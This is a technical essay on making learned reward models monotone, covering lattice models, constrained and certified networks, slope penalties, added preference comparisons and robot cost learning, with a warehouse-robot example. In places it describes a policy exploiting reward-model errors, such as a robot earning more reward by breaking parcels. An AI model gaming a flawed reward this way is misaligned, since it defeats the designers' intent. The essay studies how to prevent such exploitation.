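The average of two negative slopes is negative, so a lattice function is monotone if its corner values are correctly ordered. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) proves this for any number of features. It also proves the converse, which holds because the corner values are themselves values of the function, so a wrongly ordered pair violates monotonicity. The corner inequalities therefore exclude every non-monotone lattice function without excluding any monotone ones.

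One wrong corner value can break the constraint. Suppose few recorded shifts combined many parcels with much breakage, and an unconstrained fit gave that corner 12 instead of 2. The slope in breakage would become −7 + 9d, which is positive for any robot that delivers eight or more parcels, so the busiest robots would increase their reward by breaking things.

Other shape constraints also become inequalities between corner values. An interpolated value never exceeds the largest of the surrounding corner values, so a cap on the corners also applies to every point between them. To require that no shift with eight breakages scores higher than the idle robot, the designers lower the corner value of 2 to 0 or less. If they add a row of grid points at five breakages, they can impose the same cap on every shift with five or more.

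A lattice's reward is a weighted sum of its corner values, so the Bradley–Terry loss for fitting it to comparisons is convex in those values, and training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. In *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, Narayan and Zhao describe how Google's software library enforces the inequalities. After each training step, it moves the corner values to the nearest set that satisfies them. If a step leaves the ten-parcel corners at 10 without breakage and 10.6 with it, both move to 10.3.

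The weakness of lattices is their size. With D features, the smallest grid has 2^D corners, and full monotonicity requires D × 2^(D−1) inequalities. Two features need 4 of each, but sixteen need 65,536 corners and 524,288 inequalities. Evaluation can still be fast, because one interpolation method uses only D + 1 corners for each input. Monotonicity requires the same inequalities under this method. Gupta and colleagues used it to evaluate a twenty-feature lattice in 2 microseconds. They trained monotone lattices on up to sixteen features and hundreds of millions of examples, and reported accuracy similar to that of a random forest, a standard model that averages many decision trees.

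In practice, engineers first pass each feature through a calibrator, a one-dimensional curve made of straight segments. The curve is increasing if each joint is higher than the one before. Calibrators let a coarse lattice bend where needed to fit the data, although learning them together with the corner values makes the problem non-convex again. To handle more features, engineers combine many small lattices, each of which takes only a few inputs. A deep lattice network stacks calibrators, linear layers with non-negative weights and sets of small lattices. Like the networks above, it is monotone because every layer preserves order.

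### Constraining the slope directly

Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, start from the slope. They let an ordinary network f represent the derivative, force its output to be positive, and integrate. For the warehouse robot this gives

r(d, b) = β(d) − ∫₀ᵇ f(t, d) dt, with f > 0.

The slope in b is −f(b, d), which is always negative. Both β and f can use any architecture and depend on deliveries in any way. Any smoothly varying monotone function is the integral of its derivative, and a large enough network can approximate that derivative, so the method can approximate any such function.

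A computer has to approximate the integral by evaluating f at selected points, and it needs more points when f is steeper. The proof applies only to the exact integral, so the computed reward can violate the constraint if f has a narrow spike that the evaluation points hit for one value of b and miss for another. The formula also handles only one monotone feature. If the reward must rise with deliveries as well, β and f need further restrictions. Wehenkel and Louppe designed the method for modelling probability distributions, where one monotone input at a time is enough.

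Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, combine monotonicity with a Lipschitz constraint. They train a network g whose slope in every feature lies between −λ and λ, then add λ times each feature that should raise the output. For a harmful feature the term is subtracted, so r(d, b) = g(d, b) − λb. The proof takes one line:

∂r/∂b = ∂g/∂b − λ ≤ λ − λ = 0.

The slope of r in b can be anything from −2λ to 0. In the warehouse data, the first broken item lowers the score by 3.4 points, so λ must be at least 1.7. With λ = 1.7, the contribution of eight breakages can be anywhere between −23.6 and −6.6 in a network that fits the recorded shifts, a much wider range than ReLU with non-negative weights allows.

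The Lipschitz limit must measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences in the features, because this limits each slope of g separately. Straight-line distance would instead limit the length of the whole vector of slopes, which would prevent r from being flat in two constrained features at once. For r to be flat in both, g must have a slope of size λ in each, and the vector of those slopes has length 1.41λ, which exceeds the limit of λ.

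Nolte and colleagues rescale the weights in each layer to keep g within its limit. ReLU works poorly here because it discards part of the slope whenever a neuron is inactive, and a ReLU network under such a limit cannot even fit |x| exactly. They instead use an activation that sorts small groups of numbers and always passes on the full slope. Universality has been proved for one way of rescaling the weights but not for the one they mainly use, though they found no function it failed to approximate.

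The LHCb experiment at CERN adopted this method to decide, in real time, which particle collisions to record. The task resembles the reward problem because the important cases lie outside the training data. The physicists wanted collisions with unusually long-lived particles to score higher, but an ordinary network rejected some of the most extreme ones. The monotone network kept them, although it kept a few per cent fewer of the relevant collisions overall.

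### Proving monotonicity after training

Engineers can also train an ordinary network and check it afterwards. Liu and colleagues do this for ReLU networks, which consist of flat pieces. Within each piece the same neurons are active, and the slope is a sum over those neurons. Consider

r(b) = −3·ReLU(b) + 2·ReLU(b − 3).

The second neuron raises the reward as b grows, so a rule about signs would reject this function. Yet the reward still falls with every breakage, because the second neuron is active only when b exceeds 3, where the first neuron is also active and outweighs it. The slope is −3 up to three breakages and −1 afterwards.

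To check a larger network, Liu and colleagues give each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Inequalities restrict these variables to combinations that some input can produce. A solver then searches for the worst slope across a box of inputs, which is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with both whole-number and continuous variables. If the worst slope has the right sign, the network is monotone throughout the box. If not, they retrain with a penalty on wrong slopes that is ten times as strong, and check again. The penalty alone does not guarantee that the network is monotone, so the proof depends entirely on the solver's check.

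A restriction on weights would often exclude networks that pass certification. In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights.

The check's running time grows quickly with the size of the network. With 100 neurons in the first layer, the check took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core machine, but Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables. A solver that stops early can still give a bound good enough for a proof. They divide deeper networks into two-layer blocks and require each block to be monotone, which is enough to make the whole network monotone but is stricter than necessary. For smooth activations, they suggest bounding the curve with straight segments, while Runje and Shankaranarayana see no obvious way to extend such checks beyond ReLU.

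Sivaraman and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and correct its output. For each prediction, their tool COMET searches for the worst violation that involves the given input and replaces the network's score with the score at the other end of that violation. They prove that the corrected function is monotone. There are two versions, and the warehouse formula shows how much the choice can matter for a reward:

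- The lower envelope gives a shift the lowest score of any shift with the same deliveries and no more breakages. From three breakages on, that is d − 6.6, which is exactly the function with the flat tail.
- The upper envelope gives it the highest score of any shift with the same deliveries and at least as many breakages. If the range ends at eight, every shift scores d + 6.4, and breakage no longer costs anything.

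Both are monotone. COMET keeps the version that fits the training data better, which here would be the lower one.

Searching around a single input is much faster than searching everywhere. On the fuel-economy data, correcting one prediction took a few seconds, while finding the worst violating pair for one feature took 48 minutes. That is still slow for a reward model, since a million scores at three seconds each would take 35 days if computed one after another. COMET can also add the violations it finds to the training data and retrain. This removed 62% of violations in the test data on average, so a guarantee still requires correcting outputs at prediction time.

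### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Sartor and colleagues collected results for methods that guarantee monotonicity. The first two columns give accuracy in predicting reoffending and loan default. The third gives the mean squared error in predicting fuel economy (lower is better), and the last gives accuracy in detecting heart disease.

| Method | Reoffending | Loan default | Fuel economy | Heart disease |
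|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 10.14 | 75% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 13.34 | 86% |
| Certified after training | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | – |
| Three activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 8.37 | 89% |
| Lipschitz network plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 7.58 | 90% |
| Activation matched to weight sign | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.34 | 94% |

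The methods are nearly equal on the two larger data sets. The wide gaps appear on small data sets, such as the fuel-economy set, which has only 398 cars. Implementation also matters about as much as the choice of method. Liu and colleagues measured 67.3% accuracy on the reoffending data for their network with non-negative weights, two points below the sigmoid version in the table. Network size is a poor guide to accuracy. Nolte and colleagues' network reached 69.3% with 37 parameters, while the certified network had 23,112.

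The table doesn't include an unconstrained network for comparison, but Sivaraman and colleagues tested one. Its error on fuel economy was 9.33, and correcting its output changed that to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on which features they constrained. Accuracy on heart disease stayed at 85%, so the guarantee barely reduced accuracy in these tasks.

Tan argues that comparisons with unconstrained models can mislead, and that the useful comparison is between two models that both guarantee monotonicity. In credit scoring, lenders already get this guarantee by feeding hand-made monotone summaries of a borrower's history into monotone decision trees. Tan's own experiments, on synthetic data, found a difference beyond the range of the training data, where the tree models' scores went flat while a strictly increasing model kept ranking the cases. A reward model needs to keep ranking cases in this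 way if it is to score nine broken items as worse than eight.

### A monotone final stage for text

None of these methods applies directly to text. One or more scorers must first read the response and rate attributes such as accuracy, politeness and disclosure of private information. A small monotone model then turns the ratings into a reward. With five attributes, a lattice needs only 32 corners and 80 inequalities. Certification also becomes practical, because the solver has to check only this model and the ratings have a fixed range.

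Similar designs exist for other kinds of data. Narayan and Zhao describe a model that predicts a film's box-office takings. Unrestricted layers process the names of the director and actors, and a final monotone block combines those layers' outputs with the budget. The prediction can only rise with the budget, but it can depend on the names in any way. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell two handwritten digits apart. The solver certified that the probability of one digit rises with the output of one neuron and falls with the output of another. This guarantee does not cover how the probability changes when a pixel gets darker.

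For text, the guarantee likewise covers the attribute scores and not the response itself. If the disclosure rating rises and every other input to the final stage stays the same, the reward cannot rise. But if a response reveals an address in a form the scorer misses, it gets a low disclosure rating, and the final stage computes the reward as if the response disclosed little.

The other inputs to the final stage also matter. Engineers may want to give it an unrestricted summary of the text so that the reward can reflect qualities no attribute measures. But adding an address to a response changes the summary as well as the disclosure rating. The higher rating might lower the reward by three points while the changed summary raises it by five, for a net gain of two. The constraint would still hold, because it compares only inputs with identical summaries, and two different responses may never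 have identical summaries. Leaving out the summary prevents this, but the reward then cannot distinguish between responses with the same ratings.

Engineers also have to decide whether to keep training the scorers. In a task that combined chest X-rays with patient records, Liu and colleagues raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.3% by training the image network together with the monotone part instead of freezing it. The same change raised Nolte and colleagues' accuracy from 67.6% to 70.0%. In a reward model, joint training would let the preference data change what the disclosure rating responds to. The final stage would still be monotone in that rating, but the rating would no longer measure disclosure. Freezing the scorers prevents this but also preserves any errors they started with.

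## What do penalties and added comparisons achieve without a guarantee?

Engineers who already have a reward model and would rather not rebuild it around a special architecture can keep the network and change what training optimises. They can add a loss penalty that grows when the reward moves in the wrong direction, or add comparisons in which the ruled-out outcome loses. Both are soft constraints, so the result depends on where engineers apply them and how strongly.

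### Monotonicity hints

The oldest of these penalties works on pairs of inputs. Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, take an input x, pick one constrained feature at random and move it in the direction that should raise the output. This gives a second input x′. The monotonicity error of a model f on the pair is

E = 0 if f(x′) ≥ f(x), and (f(x) − f(x′))² otherwise.

Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ times the average of E. They derive this sum from Bayes' rule by assuming, before seeing any data, that a function becomes exponentially less probable as its average monotonicity error grows. For the warehouse robot, the loss would be

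average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + λ × average of max(0, r(d, b + δ) − r(d, b))²,

where δ is a random increase in breakage.

They tested the method on two small data sets, predicting credit-card default from six features of 666 applicants and patients' daily number of drinks from five blood tests on each of 345 patients. They set λ to 5,000 without tuning it, generated 500 pairs per feature and averaged the results over 200 random splits of the data.

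| Method | Credit: classification error | Drinking: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 23.7% | 0.873 |
| Network | 24.6% | 0.920 |
| Network, training stopped early | 23.4% | 0.871 |
| Network with hints | 21.8% | 0.830 |

On pairs not used in training, the average monotonicity error fell from 0.005115 to 0.000020 in the credit task and from 0.004967 to 0.000002 in the drinking task. Neither error reached zero. In his later paper on min-max networks, Sill described the hints as enforcing monotonicity only approximately.

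Some of the remaining violations occur because the penalty is squared. Suppose that violating the constraint by a small amount v improves the fit by g × v. The total loss then changes by −gv + λv², which is lowest at v = g/(2λ). A larger λ makes this violation smaller but never removes it, because a squared penalty has almost no slope near zero. A penalty of λv would remove it once λ exceeded g. Gupta and colleagues noted in their 2015 paper on lattices that a squared penalty does not guarantee monotonicity even for the sampled pairs. When Liu and colleagues trained networks for certification with a squared penalty on slopes, the worst slope always ended up slightly on the wrong side of zero, so they added a small constant to the penalty.

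The credit data came without descriptions of the features, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa first fitted a linear model and took the sign of each weight as the direction of monotonicity. This is risky for a reward model, because the direction inferred from recorded behaviour can be wrong, as it was for the feeding robot's spoon.

### Penalising slopes at the data points

Later methods penalise the slope itself, which modern software can compute for any smooth network. Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, call theirs a point-wise loss. (Akhil Gupta, the first author, is not the Gupta of the lattice papers.) For features that should raise the output, they minimise

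ordinary loss + Σᵢ max(0, −Σⱼ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ),

where i runs over the training examples and j over the constrained features.

The inner sum adds the slopes before checking their sign, so a correct slope in one feature can offset a wrong one in another. Suppose the warehouse reward should rise with deliveries d and with −b, where b is the number of broken items. The slopes are 1 and 4 − 1.2b, which sum to 5 − 1.2b. With four broken items, the slope in −b is −0.8, which is wrong, but the sum is +0.2, so the penalty is zero. The loss therefore only encourages the output to rise when all the constrained features increase together by equal amounts, which is weaker than monotonicity in each feature.

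The study compared the point-wise loss with deep lattice networks, which guarantee monotonicity. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. To measure monotonicity, it varied one feature across its whole range for each record and counted the records for which the prediction never moved the wrong way. In predicting high incomes from census data, the lattice network had an AUC of 0.917 and the point-wise loss 0.908. Under the point-wise loss, predictions were monotone in education for 85.6% of people, so for about one person in seven, some increase in education lowered the prediction. In an airline's data on sales of add-ons, the point-wise loss had the higher AUC (0.722 against 0.708), and its predictions were monotone in price for 98.5% of customers.

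The airline model also trained faster, in 1,375 seconds compared with 7,770 for the lattice network. But that was the largest lattice network they tried, and a smaller one reached an AUC of 0.709 in 277 seconds. They suggest that some of the remaining violations reflect real patterns in the data. That may be true for census records, but it can't explain a violation for a shift with eight breakages, because the data include no such shifts.

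*PenDer* (Gupta, Marla and colleagues, 2021) checks each feature separately and adjusts the strength of the penalty during training. Let cᵢₖ be the derivative that should be non-negative for feature k at training example i, and let vᵢₖ = max(0, −cᵢₖ) be the violation. A first derivative gives monotonicity and a second derivative gives convexity. With n training examples and an ordinary loss F, the method minimises

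F + Σₖ (μₖ/n) Σᵢ vᵢₖ² + Σₖ (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢₖ vᵢₖ.

This is an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for constrained optimisation that combines a squared penalty with a linear one. Each λᵢₖ starts at zero and grows by μₖvᵢₖ after every round, so it keeps growing as long as its example violates the constraint. The method also multiplies μₖ by 2, 5 or 10 when the squared penalty stops improving on held-out data.

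The linear term reduces the small violations that a squared penalty leaves behind. In a single example where a violation v improves the fit by v and μ is fixed at 10, the best v in the first round is 1/20 = 0.05. The multiplier then rises to 0.5, which halves the benefit of violating the constraint, so the next round gives v = 0.025. The violation halves in every round, even though μ stays the same.

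The experiments covered law school admissions, used car prices and the airline's add-ons. Each shape percentage below is the share of test cases that kept the required shape as one feature varied across its range in the data.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary network | Lattice | PenDer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Accuracy | 75.24% | 74.87% | 74.87% |
| | Rises with admission test score | 44% | 100% | 100% |
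| Used cars | Average price error | $1,941 | $2,080 | $1,982 |
| | Falls with mileage | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| | Convex in mileage | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Airline | Accuracy | 66.55% | 64.28% | 66.39% |
| | Falls with price | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| | Convex in price | 16% | 100% | 98% |

The lattices reached 100% by becoming flat in the constrained feature. Their average slope was zero in all three tasks, so the admission test score, for example, had no effect on the predicted chance of admission. PenDer kept an average slope of 0.07 in that task, half that of the ordinary network. A reward model unaffected by breakage would also satisfy the constraint, but it would give the robot no reason to be careful. Designers should therefore check the size of the slope as well as its sign.

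PenDer's scores show that a soft method can work very well inside the range of the data. The law school task had 128,000 training examples, and the check covered only feature values between the lowest and highest in the data set. In the warehouse robot's data, that range ends at three broken items.

### Why the warehouse penalty is zero

The slope of the warehouse reward in b is −4 + 1.2b. At the recorded values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 broken items, it is −4, −2.8, −1.6 and −0.4. All four slopes are negative, as required, so a slope penalty computed on the recorded shifts is zero. Its gradient is also zero, so increasing the penalty's weight has no effect. PenDer's multipliers would stay at their starting value of zero. Training would return the same parabola as before. At eight breakages, its slope is +5.6, and a shift with ten deliveries gets a reward of 16.4.

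Monotonicity hints see a little further, because they compare each input with a shifted copy. If δ can be as large as 1, a recorded shift with three breakages is sometimes paired with one close to four, and the parabola rises slightly between them. But training can remove this violation with a very small change. Consider a breakage contribution of

0.56b² − 3.92b.

It equals −3.4, −5.6 and −6.7 for one, two and three breakages, nearly the same as the original values. It is also −6.7 at four, so no pair that starts from a recorded shift violates the constraint. At eight breakages it is +4.5, which is still higher than the value for breaking nothing.

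Sill and Abu-Mostafa drew x from a Gaussian fitted to the training inputs, so some samples fall somewhat outside the range of the data. But if the recorded shifts are spread evenly over zero to three breakages, eight breakages is almost six standard deviations from the mean, so a sample of a few thousand pairs would almost never include it.

### Where to sample the penalty

Designers can fix this by computing the penalty at unrecorded points, which needs no new labels. If they draw b uniformly between 0 and 8, the average squared violation of the warehouse parabola is 6.1, so reducing the penalty now requires changing the parabola.

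The result depends on the model. A parabola cannot fit the recorded shifts closely and also keep falling up to eight breakages. One that does keep falling, such as 0.2b² − 3.2b, contributes −3.0, −5.6 and −7.8 at one, two and three breakages, so the third breakage subtracts 2.2 points, rather than the 1.0 estimated from the data. The value of λ would determine the trade-off between fit and shape. A flexible network could avoid this conflict by fitting those shifts closely and levelling off beyond their range.

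A penalty of zero at finitely many points does not prove that there is no violation elsewhere. An expected penalty of zero would prove this if the distribution gave every neighbourhood in the domain some probability, as it does in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), which applies slope penalties to the prices of catastrophe bonds. But a computer estimates that expectation from finitely many points. *GC-ART* (2026), which adjusts the brightness of images through learned curves, penalises decreases between 32 grid points and acknowledges that this does not guarantee monotonicity.

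Liu and colleagues drew 1,024 new points at every training step so that the samples would cover the domain well over thousands of steps. But if violations occupied a millionth of the domain, training would sample one only about once in a thousand steps. A policy can find that region by searching for high rewards instead of sampling at random.

Uniform sampling also works poorly with many features because the draws concentrate near the boundary, while real data usually occupy a small region elsewhere. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) illustrate this concentration in *Monotonicity Regularization* with a ball of radius 1. In n dimensions, the chance that a uniformly drawn point lies more than half a unit from the centre is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 75% in two dimensions and 99.9% in ten.

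They solve this by mixing points. For each batch of training data, they draw an equal number of uniform random points and combine the two sets. They then pick 1,024 random pairs from the combined set and replace each pair with a weighted average, using a random weight between 0 and 1. The averages fall among the data, among the random points and in the space between them. In the warehouse example, averaging a recorded shift with two breakages and a random one with eight, weighted equally, gives a point at five breakages, where the parabola's slope is +2.

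They trained each model 20 times and measured how often at least one constrained feature had a slope with the wrong sign. In each cell below, the first number is for uniform random points and the second for real test data.

| Where the penalty was sampled | Reoffending (13 features) | Loans (33 features) | Blog posts (280 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.5% / 92.8% | 99.1% / 100% | 76.2% / 76.3% |
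| Uniform random points | 0.01% / 2.2% | 0% / 6.9% | 0.05% / 79.0% |
| Training data | 6.4% / 0% | 14.5% / 0.04% | 3.9% / 0.02% |
| Mixtures | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.02% |

Each penalty reduced violations at the kind of points where it was applied. On the blog data, uniform sampling almost eliminated violations at random points but did not reduce them for real posts. The penalties reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On the loan data, prediction error rose from 0.221 to between 0.228 and 0.230, depending on the penalty.

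Another experiment comes closer to the situation of a reward model, whose inputs change as the policy learns. Monteiro and colleagues generated synthetic data and altered the process that produced the test inputs. With 500 features, 100 of them constrained, the violation rate on the altered test set was 90.0% without a penalty, 19.9% with uniform sampling, 5.6% with sampling from the training data and 0.42% with mixtures.

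Mixtures are therefore the best default of the three, but designers still have to choose the box that the random points are drawn from. If the box stops at three broken items, no mixture will contain a fourth. The violation rates are also averages over points that nobody selected for their reward, so the violations behind a rate of 0.42% may still include the outcomes that training would steer a policy toward. Adding samples from the current policy would help. So would searching for violations directly with a solver, as Sivaraman and colleagues did, although Monteiro and colleagues describe that search as computationally demanding.

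### Adding comparisons that the ruled-out outcome loses

A slope penalty requires breakage to be an input against which the reward's slope can be measured. A comparison needs only two outcomes, so it is easier to use with text. If designers never want an answer to include a stranger's home address, they can take an ordinary answer, write a copy that includes an address, and mark the original as preferred. They can generate thousands of these pairs without an annotator.

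An added comparison acts directly on the mistake, unlike a penalty on the recorded shifts. Suppose the designers record that ten deliveries with no breakages are better than ten with eight breakages. The fitted reward gives these shifts 10 and 16.4 points respectively, so the better shift scores 6.4 points lower. The Bradley–Terry loss for this pair is also about 6.4, and training will adjust the reward strongly to reduce it.

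Added comparisons keep pushing the two rewards apart after their order is correct. A monotonicity penalty falls to zero once the rewards are equal, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss still pushes at half its full strength there and at about 5% when the winner is three points ahead. If the ruled-out outcome loses every comparison, training keeps widening the gap until other data or a penalty on large weights holds it back. Designers can set a target gap by letting the ruled-out outcome win occasionally; 95 losses in 100 comparisons correspond to a gap of 2.9 points. They then have to decide how much worse the outcome is, which the inequality r(d, b + 1) ≤ r(d, b) does not specify.

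### How the winner can lose reward

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) found in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that training a model on the comparison "y is better than z" often fails to both raise the reward of y and lower that of z. They trained six Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. After individual training steps, the score of the preferred response sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and so did the score of the rejected one.

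The way learned scores are expected to respond to a new comparison has been called monotonicity. This is different from monotonicity in a feature, which describes how the reward responds to a change in the outcome. A reward model can have either property without the other.

The failure follows from the arithmetic of a training step. Let ∇r(y) be the gradient of y's reward, meaning the list of its slopes with respect to each of the model's parameters. A small step on the comparison "y beats z" moves the parameters by η(∇r(y) − ∇r(z)), where η is positive. To first order, the rewards change as follows:

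- Change in r(y) = η(‖∇r(y)‖² − ∇r(y)·∇r(z))
- Change in r(z) = η(∇r(y)·∇r(z) − ‖∇r(z)‖²)
- Change in y's lead over z = η‖∇r(y) − ∇r(z)‖²

y's lead over z can't shrink, because its change is a squared length. But y's reward can still fall, because both rewards depend on the same parameters and a step that lowers z's reward may also lower y's. This happens if the two gradients point in similar directions and z's is long enough.

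This can happen even with a linear reward and two features. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which item a has features (1, 0) and item b has (2, 0). Adding a comparison that prefers a to b lowers the weight on the first feature, so a's reward falls and b's falls twice as much. A third item with features (0, 1) keeps its reward and may now rank above a, although nobody compared the two.

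Adding a comparison can raise the reward of the losing outcome, which is dangerous when designers want to rule that outcome out. Suppose a warehouse reward is linear in two features, the number of deliveries and a flag for whether someone was hurt. Designers add the comparison "ten deliveries without an injury beat eight deliveries with one", so the winner's features are (10, 0) and the loser's are (8, 1). An update with step size η = 0.01 raises the weight on deliveries by 0.02 and lowers the weight on injury by 0.01. The winner's reward rises by 10 × 0.02 = 0.20, but the loser's also rises, by 8 × 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.15.

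The added comparison improved the order of the two shifts, as intended. But the idle robot, with features (0, 0), still has a reward of zero, so a shift that hurts someone has gained 0.15 points relative to doing nothing. Training on the comparison pushed the model more toward rewarding deliveries than toward penalizing injuries.

Matching the pair solves the problem in this example. If both shifts have eight deliveries, the weight on deliveries does not change, so the shift with the injury loses 0.01 points and the safe shift keeps its score. The answers with and without an address are matched in the same way. But in a neural network, two answers that differ by one line can still have gradients that differ in many parameters, so matching makes the side effect less likely but does not rule it out.

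### What an added comparison does guarantee

Bareilles and colleagues prove a result about the lead that does not depend on a particular training step. They call it local pairwise monotonicity. It says that if engineers add the comparison "y beats z" with a small enough weight and refit the model near its previous solution, y's lead over z will not shrink. The theorem assumes that:

- the reward is a smooth function of the parameters;
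- the loss for one comparison is smooth and always decreases as the winner's lead grows;
- the old parameters are a strict local minimum of the old loss, with positive curvature in every direction;
- the lead of y over z responds to at least some change in the parameters.

The Bradley–Terry loss meets the second condition, so DPO does too. Some alternatives, such as IPO, do not meet it. IPO pulls every lead towards 1, so a new comparison can shrink a lead that is already greater than 1.

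The proof calculates how far the minimum moves. Let g be the gradient of y's lead, H the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss and ε the weight of the new comparison. For small ε, the lead changes by approximately

ε × α × gᵀH⁻¹g,

where α is positive because the loss decreases with the lead. H describes how strongly the old data resist movement in each direction. When the curvature is positive everywhere, gᵀH⁻¹g is positive for any g other than zero, so the lead grows.

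For linear rewards, the result extends to comparisons of any weight if a penalty on large coefficients gives the loss a single minimum. This covers the warehouse formula, which is linear in its coefficients on d, b and b². Large networks fit the assumptions less well, because their loss is often flat in some directions and engineers commonly stop training before it reaches a minimum.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the preferred outcome's lead over the ruled-out one grows. The lead can stay negative, so an improvement from −6.4 to −6.3 is enough. The ruled-out outcome can still gain on a third outcome, as the shift with the injury gained on the idle robot. The theorem also covers only the pair the designers added, so an answer that discloses an address in a different format may keep its high score.

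Bareilles and colleagues give a condition under which the preferred item's own reward cannot fall. The condition is that, in a matrix with one row and one column for every possible response, each diagonal entry is at least as large as every other entry in its row. They consider this highly unlikely for a language model, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

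### Models in which the winner never loses

A Bradley–Terry model with a separate parameter for each item guarantees that a preferred item's score never falls, as long as the model also penalises large scores. But it learns nothing about items that nobody has compared, so it gives them all a score of zero, including the shift with eight breakages.

Fageot and colleagues looked for models that generalise and keep the guarantee. In their models, an item's score is a weighted sum of its features, and an optional term in the loss pulls the scores of similar items together. They prove that the guarantee holds if the features form what they call a diffusion embedding. To test for this, one adds a positive number λ to the diagonal of the matrix of dot products between the items' features, then inverts the result. For every λ, each off-diagonal entry of the inverse must be zero or negative, and each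 diagonal entry must exceed the combined size of the other entries in its row. The items (1, 0) and (2, 0) fail this test when λ is small.

The name comes from an analogy in which each comparison pumps heat from the loser to the winner. Heat also spreads between similar items, but under this condition the winner never ends up colder than before.

Sorting items into classes satisfies the condition. Each item's score is then the sum of a score for its class and a score of its own. Designers could put all shifts with five or more breakages into one class. When a few of these shifts lose comparisons, the class score would normally fall, which would also lower the scores of shifts in the class that nobody has compared. The designers would have to define the classes by hand, much as they chose the threshold for an upper bound.

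The experimental support comes only from synthetic data. With 25 items and 500 comparisons, a model that used both features and an individual score for each item had a lower error than models that used only one of the two. Random features rarely gave the guarantee when there were many more items than features, as is normal for a language model. Adding individual scores helped considerably, but nobody can store one for every possible response.

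Designers can also rate an outcome as bad without comparing it with a better one. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) describes a model that learns from both comparisons and ratings, and proves that lowering an outcome's rating never raises its score relative to a fixed zero. Adding a new rating lowers the score if that rating is below the model's prediction.

In the linear example, a low rating for eight deliveries with an injury would always lower that shift's reward, but mostly by lowering the weight on deliveries. A step of the same size as before, η = 0.01, lowers that weight by 0.08 and the weight on injury by 0.01. The shift with the injury loses 0.65 points, and the safe shift with ten deliveries loses 0.80. Training would still need a matched comparison to show that the injury was the problem.

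## What happened when learned rewards were constrained in robotics?

Most of the accuracy figures so far came from prediction tasks, where no policy learns to exploit the model's worst errors. In robotics, researchers have trained policies on constrained rewards. A constraint can speed up learning by giving the policy a clearer direction early on, or it can stop a ruled-out outcome from earning a high reward. Most of the experiments measured the effect on learning speed.

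Much of this work constrains the reward over time instead of over a named feature. Someone demonstrates a task, and the researchers assume that the demonstration makes steady progress, so the reward should rise from each moment to the next:

r(xₜ₊₁) ≥ r(xₜ),

where xₜ is the state at time t. This suits robots that see through cameras, because nobody has to specify which measurement ought to increase.

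### Costs that fall along a demonstration

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (*Guided Cost Learning*, 2016) used this assumption to learn a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. In their model, an expert chooses a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)), where c(τ) is the trajectory's total cost. Training lowers the cost of the demonstrated trajectories and raises the cost of those the current policy produces. For one task they had 20 demonstrations and a cost network with about 16,000 parameters, so many cost functions would have fit the demonstrations. They added two penalties to narrow the choice.

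The first discourages the cost from rising along a demonstration:

Σₜ max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)².

The second discourages changes in the cost's slope over time, both in demonstrations and in the policy's own trajectories:

Σₜ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]².

Finn and colleagues say the first penalty encourages a strict decrease in cost, but the printed formula is looser. The cost could rise by 0.9 at every step, or 89 over one of their 100-step episodes, without being penalized. Changing the −1 to +1 would require the cost to fall by at least 1 per step to avoid the penalty, and the sign may be a misprint.

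The penalties were tested by removing one at a time in two simulated tasks, an arm reaching past obstacles and an arm inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep. The monotonicity penalty improved performance in three of four settings. The slope penalty improved performance in all four, and the arm failed to insert the peg without it. Smoothness therefore seems to have mattered more than monotonicity, possibly because only the slope penalty applied to the policy's own trajectories, which included states that no demonstration covered.

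They also trained a real robot to put a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup. The robot placed the plate correctly every time and poured 84.7% of the almonds into the cup. With an earlier method, it never placed the plate correctly and poured only 10% of the almonds into the cup. Both methods used the same two penalties, so the penalties cannot explain the gap.

In the pouring task, when the researchers kept the finished cost fixed and trained a new policy on it, only 34% of the almonds reached the cup. The successful policy had learned alongside the cost, which training kept correcting as the policy changed. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills, the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally.

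### What steady progress leaves open

The steady-progress inequality compares neighbouring states on a demonstrated path, so it restricts the reward's slope only along that path. The faulty reward that Tien and colleagues' feeding robot learned would satisfy the inequality, because that reward rises at every step as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The reward is wrong only once the spoon has passed the mouth, beyond the end of the demonstration.

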